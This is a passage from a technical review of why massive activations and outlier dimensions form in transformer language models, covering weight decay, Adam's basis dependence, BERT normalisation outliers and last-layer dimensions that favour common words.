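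with no push along $w$ at all. The exponent alone therefore doesn't show that the loss favours larger outliers. Measurements in Pythia-410m help here. At three checkpoints, the rescaled push was above the decay coefficient for the largest dimensions and near zero for randomly chosen ones, so sideways steps are probably not the whole story.

Balance also fails to explain the decline after the peak. In the 51-million-parameter model, with $\kappa=0.1$, the length of the writing weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation per unit of weight length fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the activation shrank by about 19%. McClendon and colleagues say they have not established why. The cause may lie one step earlier in the feed-forward formula, because a hidden unit whose input rows shortened, or matched the first token less well, would write a smaller activation through the same down weights.

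### Weight decay at 7 billion parameters

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the training settings of their 7-billion-parameter SwiGLU baseline, including the weight decay. AdamW's $\beta_2$ sets how many steps its running average of squared gradients covers, roughly 20 at 0.95 and roughly 1,000 at 0.999.

| Change | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (decay 0.1, $\beta_2=0.95$) | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
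| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |
| Constant learning rate | 10.7 | 2,870 | 56.8% |
| $\beta_2=0.9$ | 10.1 | 2,832 | 49.0% |
| $\beta_2=0.999$ | 10.7 | 1,855 | 20.9% |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, as the balance account predicts, in a model over a hundred times the size of McClendon and colleagues'. The larger activation brought no visible benefit, since perplexity got worse and sinks became less common. If massive activations grew only as far as gradient pressure required, a model with fewer sinks should not have had an activation three times as large, so without decay, growth apparently continues well beyond any useful size.

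The two studies agree less well on the effect of the learning rate. In the 51-million-parameter model, a declining learning rate made the median activation fall further, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, the declining schedule ended with a larger outlier than the constant one. The studies measured different quantities, and the 7-billion-parameter figures are single endpoints, so the results may not actually conflict.

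Weight decay can improve the alignment of gate and up rows and still reduce outliers in the same network, because it also shortens the rows, and length matters more. The larger activation in the run without decay is therefore compatible with the claim that decay aligns the rows. Even if removing decay halved the gain by leaving rows at right angles that would otherwise be perfectly aligned, $w\alpha\beta$ would have to grow only by a factor of 6.4 to more than triple the activation, which takes an 86% increase in each of the three lengths. The preprint does not report the alignment in the run without decay, which would show how large each effect is.

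### Which dimensions become massive

The balance condition does not determine which dimensions will hold the massive activations. These dimensions vary with the random seed but settle early within a run. McClendon and colleagues found that in Pythia-410m, the three dimensions that ranked highest at step 143,000 were already the top three by about step 4,000, after some 8 billion tokens, and remained so throughout. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation moved from dimension 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it remained from about step 5,000.

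A dimension that is large early in training doesn't always stay large. In Pythia-410m, the fourth-ranked dimension later collapsed, and the top three's share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training. These three dimensions seem to compensate for one another. At step 16,000, setting any one of them to zero reduced attention to the first token by at most 0.015, while setting all three to zero reduced it by 0.08.

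AdamW helps to keep these dimensions large. The raw push on their weights, measured as the average gradient divided by the weight, was around 0.0001. This is far below Pythia's decay coefficient of 0.01, so without AdamW's scaling, decay would have shrunk the weights. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, which can make a weak but steady push much larger. For example, suppose a weight of 0.05 has an average gradient of 0.000005 and a typical gradient size of 0.005. The division raises the push from 0.0001 to 0.02, twice the decay coefficient.

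The raw gradient at a massive activation should be weak. When one entry $m$ dominates a vector, RMSNorm turns every other entry $h_j$ into about $\sqrt d\,h_j/m$, so the effect of changing $m$ falls as $1/m^2$. Increasing $m$ from 100 to 2,600 makes the next layer's input about 676 times less sensitive to the outlier. An optimiser that followed raw gradients would therefore do much less to maintain it.

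However, AdamW's rescaling does not explain which dimensions survive, because the push was similar for those that survived and those that collapsed. McClendon and colleagues also tested whether the number of survivors depended on total attention to the sink, and found practically no correlation across seeds. They do not explain what determines which dimensions survive.

### Why outliers line up with single dimensions

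Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies, may also help confine outliers to a few dimensions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from the fact that one can rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the function the network computes. A large feature therefore has no obvious reason to lie along one dimension. A rotation that spread a value of 2,600 evenly over 4,096 dimensions would leave about 41 in each.

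Elhage and colleagues measured concentration with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for normally distributed entries and approaches $d$ when one entry dominates. In a 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis stayed high after they replaced the per-dimension gains with a single shared one, which ruled out normalisation as the cause. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. The residual stream's kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3 and the loss hardly changed, which made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. The Adam optimiser was the main remaining candidate, but they said they had not proved that it was the cause.

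Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinates because it rescales each weight separately. Its first step has the same size for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so a gradient of $(3, 0)$ gives a step in the direction $(1, 0)$. If we turn the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes $(2.1, 2.1)$, and Adam's step is in the direction $(1, 1)$ and 41% longer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same step in both cases.

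Caples and Neuhaus, in a LessWrong forum post, compared Adam with SGD in a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed around zero with SGD. Adam reached the same loss in about a sixteenth of the steps. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for GPT-2 models, with kurtosis of 140 for Adam, 70 for RMSProp (which also rescales each weight's update) and about 3 for SGD. The SGD model in that paper had the worst perplexity, so its low kurtosis may partly reflect weaker learning, but the 12-million-parameter models had the same loss.

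Kaul and colleagues then designed OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed. It multiplies the gradients by orthogonal matrices, so Adam computes its running averages in different coordinates from the weights. Combining OrthoAdam with a softmax that lets a head's attention sum to less than one reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 and the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%. The modified softmax alone had removed the attention sinks but not the outliers. In these models, the outliers occur in the same dimensions at every position and are most extreme at the first.

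They report no loss of performance with OrthoAdam. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well under random rotations of the parameter space, which would suggest that OrthoAdam should perform somewhat worse. The type of rotation may matter, but the two findings have not been reconciled.

The largest test is in Park and colleagues' *Outlier-Safe Pretraining for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025). According to McClendon and colleagues, Park's team replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring particular dimensions, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens without the usual outliers. Several optimisers could avoid favouring particular dimensions. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) doesn't study outliers, but it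 proves, for a model built from two factored matrices, that gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon respect the symmetry, while Adam and RMSProp do not.

A model with a kurtosis of 3 may still contain the amplifier. If a hidden unit's down weights point in an arbitrary direction, the unit can make the first token's vector extremely long but spread that length over thousands of dimensions, so kurtosis would be normal and no single value would look massive. The optimiser experiments therefore explain why outliers concentrate in a few dimensions better than they explain why the vector grows. Measuring the length of the first token's vector in the SGD and OrthoAdam models would show whether a hidden amplifier remains.

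### Rival causes, or causes of the amplifier?

Most of these accounts concern why training gives a feed-forward layer the weights to produce the outlier activation. They are compatible with feed-forward amplification on the forward pass, since none of them attributes the activation to another component. V-scale is the best evidence that the causes in training come first, because weakening attention's gradients led to smaller feed-forward outputs. The accounts do conflict with a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which having a feed-forward amplifier is enough to explain why outliers form.

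The link to the amplifier's own weights is still indirect. McClendon and colleagues grouped attention and feed-forward weights together, and they tested how training repairs an outlier only in the 51-million-parameter model. Training rebuilt the outlier after they removed it by setting its writing weights to zero, and shrank it after they doubled those weights. Both happened with and without weight decay, so decay is not the only thing that limits the outlier's size.

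Training may regulate the length of the whole vector rather than the outlier. In the small model, training removed 73% of the excess within 300 steps when the outlier alone was doubled, and 71% when the 16 largest dimensions were scaled up to give the vector the same root-mean-square. This comparison requires other dimensions similar in size to the outlier, which fully trained Pythia models mostly lack. In LLaMA2-7B, a couple of entries account for almost the whole vector, so regulating its length would be practically the same as regulating the massive activations.

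## Does the explanation cover dimensions that are extreme for most tokens?

An outlier dimension has large values at most tokens, so whatever makes those values large must respond to nearly every input. An amplifier with a rare trigger direction cannot produce such a dimension by itself.

A model can have outlier dimensions without massive activations. Qiu and colleagues, who call outlier dimensions "residual sinks", found one (dimension 1572) in Qwen3-Next, where no value they measured in the residual stream exceeded 38.5. Their model with linear attention in every layer also lost its massive activations but kept its outlier dimensions. Massive activations can also occur in an outlier dimension. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is unusually large at most other tokens too. In LLaMA2-7B, however, massive activations never occurred in outlier dimensions.

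### Normalisation weights in BERT

Early research attributed outlier dimensions to normalisation. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once and fills in masked words. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, whose learned gains and biases directly set the size of the layer's output. The bias is the same for every token, so it can make a dimension large for all tokens without any trigger.

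In BERT-base, two dimensions, 308 and 381, have a gain and a bias that are both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in these dimensions. Setting the 48 gains and biases for these dimensions to zero raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 others barely changed it. In a smaller BERT trained for the study, the outlying gains and biases began to diverge after about 50,000 steps.

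GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so each layer ends with the feed-forward output instead of a LayerNorm. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed GPT-2's feed-forward output weights for individual dimensions. Doing this for one dimension raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but doing it for six raised perplexity more than 300-fold. This suggests that feed-forward layers write to the dimensions that matter most, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from attention, which also writes to them.

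### Word frequency as a cause

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that tokens common in the training data tended to have larger values in the same two BERT dimensions. The correlation with frequency was strongest in the early layers for dimension 308 and in the middle layers for dimension 381.

To test whether frequency is a cause, they trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text and removed each model's most damaging outlier dimension. They measured accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

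| Training text | Accuracy | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The last row supports the frequency explanation, since flattening the distribution of tokens left no dimension that the model depended on heavily. But the flattened text was also partly nonsense and produced a worse model, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could account for some of the difference. The second row fits a simple version of the explanation poorly, because the separator is one of the most common tokens and making it rarer made the outlier dimension more important. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on an important outlier dimension when it has only one.

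### Last-layer outliers and common words

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of outlier dimensions in newer models. It examines the last layer of eight models that predict text from left to right, and concludes that these dimensions usually push the model towards frequent words.

They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and recorded the vector from which it predicts the next token. They then pooled the magnitudes for all dimensions and passages and counted the largest 1% as extreme. A dimension is an outlier dimension if its median value is extreme, meaning it is extreme for at least half of the passages. This definition measures consistency more than size, because every network has a largest 1%. The outlier dimensions were also large, averaging at least 8.8 standard deviations above the mean magnitude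 in every model. None contained a massive activation.

Macocco and colleagues then set either the outlier dimensions or all the other dimensions to zero. The table shows how accurately the models predicted the next token and how many distinct tokens they predicted.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy: full model | Without them | With only them | Distinct tokens: full model | Without them | With only them |
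|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
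| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions made predictions less accurate and more varied. With only those dimensions left, the models mostly predicted a few common tokens. Pythia-12B, for example, chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Such guesses are occasionally right, since "the" or "a" is the correct answer 7.5% of the time.

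The effect arises in the last step of the computation, where the model takes the dot product of the final vector with each row of its unembedding matrix. Each row corresponds to one token in the vocabulary, and the dot product is that token's score, called its logit. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logit of "the", which on its own multiplies the token's odds by about 150. They add a similar amount even in contexts where the model correctly predicts a rarer token such as "States", so the other 5,084 dimensions have to outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues therefore describe the outlier dimensions as a constant term that favours common words whatever the context.

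A simple check of the constant-term account would be to replace each outlier dimension with its average value. If the account is right, this should do much less damage than setting the dimension to zero, as it does for massive activations.

The remaining three models don't fit this pattern. The outlier dimensions of OPT and Gemma contribute almost nothing to the logits of common words. StableLM depends heavily on its outlier dimensions, but removing them makes its predictions less varied. Dimensions with large values for most tokens evidently don't serve the same purpose in every model.

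The bias of the final LayerNorm can also make a model favour common words. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) removed this bias from GPT-2 models, which then predicted common words less often. The divergence between predictions and actual word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only to 0.17 in the largest GPT-2. RMSNorm has no bias, so models that use it need another source for a constant term. That might be why Llama and Mistral use outlier dimensions to favour common words, although Gemma also lacks the bias and doesn't seem to do this.

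Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted common words more often after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier. Where the dimensions are removed may matter just as much. Puccetti and colleagues removed them from every layer, which also stopped BERT from attending to special tokens and punctuation. A model with that much damage may predict common words by default.

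### Tracing the dimensions to the weights

To find out which weights make these dimensions large, Macocco and colleagues examined the last feed-forward layer's down projection. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate channels. Each channel measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a singular value and writes it along an output direction, the left singular vector. Consider a down projection with two hidden units and two output dimensions:

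$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\-0.4&0.3\end{pmatrix}
=5\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}
+0.5\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading singular vector is $(1,0)$, so the strong channel writes only to the first dimension. Hidden values of $(1,1)$ give an output of $(7,-0.1)$, and $(1,2)$ gives $(11,0.2)$. If we rotated both output directions by 45 degrees, hidden values of $(1,1)$ would give about $(5.0,4.9)$, and neither dimension would be much larger than the other.

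In Pythia-12B, the extreme entries of the leading singular vectors fall disproportionately in the outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues defined a spike as an entry more than three standard deviations from the vector's mean. The first singular vector has 7 spikes, 4 of them in outlier dimensions, and the second has 43, 25 of them in outlier dimensions. About 0.3 of those 43 would be expected there by chance. The final LayerNorm shows the same pattern, with 16 of the 52 spikes in its gains and 20 of the 39 in its biases falling in outlier dimensions. Most of the other models are similar, but in Llama and OPT the overlap appears only in the down projection, and in StableLM it is clearest in the normalisation gains.

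The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show that the down projection makes these dimensions extreme for most inputs. In the two-dimensional example, hidden values of $(4,-3)$ give $(0,-2.5)$, because they have no component along the strong channel's input direction. For the dimensions to be extreme for most inputs, the hidden values must have a steady component along that direction, and the weights alone don't show whether they do.

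The final normalisation could also produce some of the outliers by itself. The model applies it before calculating the logits, so an unusually large gain can enlarge a dimension that was ordinary in the residual stream. This may be one reason most last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers.

Qiu and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for outliers inside the network. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 was large at nearly every token, but its normalisation gains were far below 1, falling to 0.004 in one case. Such a dimension can still rescale the others, but it has little direct influence. Boosting common words requires direct influence on the output, so the two teams are probably describing different kinds of outlier dimension.

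### Did the dimensions come before their function?

Macocco and colleagues repeated their experiment on 15 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, eight of which are in the table.

| Step | Outlier dimensions | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy: full model | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
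| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 4,000 the model had 38 outlier dimensions, and removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. At the end of training it had fewer, but removing 36 lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. This suggests that some dimensions became large first and the model came to depend on them later. They may have become large because they helped with rescaling or because Adam tends to concentrate outliers in single dimensions.

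However, the early dimensions did have some function. Removing them at step 3,000 already increased the number of distinct predicted tokens by 6%, compared with 48% at the end. Only 7 of the 22 dimensions at step 3,000 were still outliers in the finished model, so most of the dimensions that eventually boosted common words were not the ones that had grown first.

The model began predicting common words before any of these dimensions emerged. At step 500, it already predicted "the", "that" and "and" too often, and removing its single outlier dimension made no difference. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the outlier dimensions later took on this function, so the other dimensions could respond to context.

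They could not check the order in a second model. OLMo2-13B was the only other model with suitable public checkpoints, and its outlier dimensions already behaved as in the finished model by the first checkpoint.

### Which parts of the feed-forward account carry over

The part of the explanation that applies best to outlier dimensions is writing through the down projection. The singular vectors support this, and there is also some evidence from training. In Qiu and colleagues' models with gated attention, outlier dimensions held most of the remaining extreme values, and the sigmoid gate also shrank the largest activation. Feed-forward layers therefore probably affect the size of outlier dimensions too. Tracing the last layer step by step would show how much of that size comes from the down projection and how much from normalisation.

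The early amplifying layer does not explain the dimensions that become outliers only in the last layer, but it might contribute to those that are large throughout the network. In the 290-million-parameter standard model from *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, one dimension was the top outlier in 92% of layers, and the residual stream could have carried its value forward from an early layer.

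The explanation also has to drop the rare trigger direction, but its quadratic formula can produce large values in another way. Suppose that 2,000 SwiGLU hidden units have aligned gate and up rows of length 1, that the units' directions are all perpendicular, and that each unit has a down weight of 0.02 into the same dimension. An ordinary token's squared projection onto each direction averages 1, and SiLU halves the average output by closing the gate for negative inputs. Together the units add about 20 to the dimension at nearly every token, with a typical variation of only about 1. Even a token that pointed exactly along one of the directions would get only about 82. GELU layers such as Pythia's could produce large values at most tokens more easily, because their hidden values are almost never far below zero.

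A massive activation requires the matrix $S_k$ to have one very large eigenvalue, while this kind of outlier dimension requires the eigenvalues to have a large sum, even if none is much larger than the others. Researchers could compute the largest eigenvalue and the sum from the weights of the last layer, though the sum predicts the average output only if the inputs have no strongly preferred direction.
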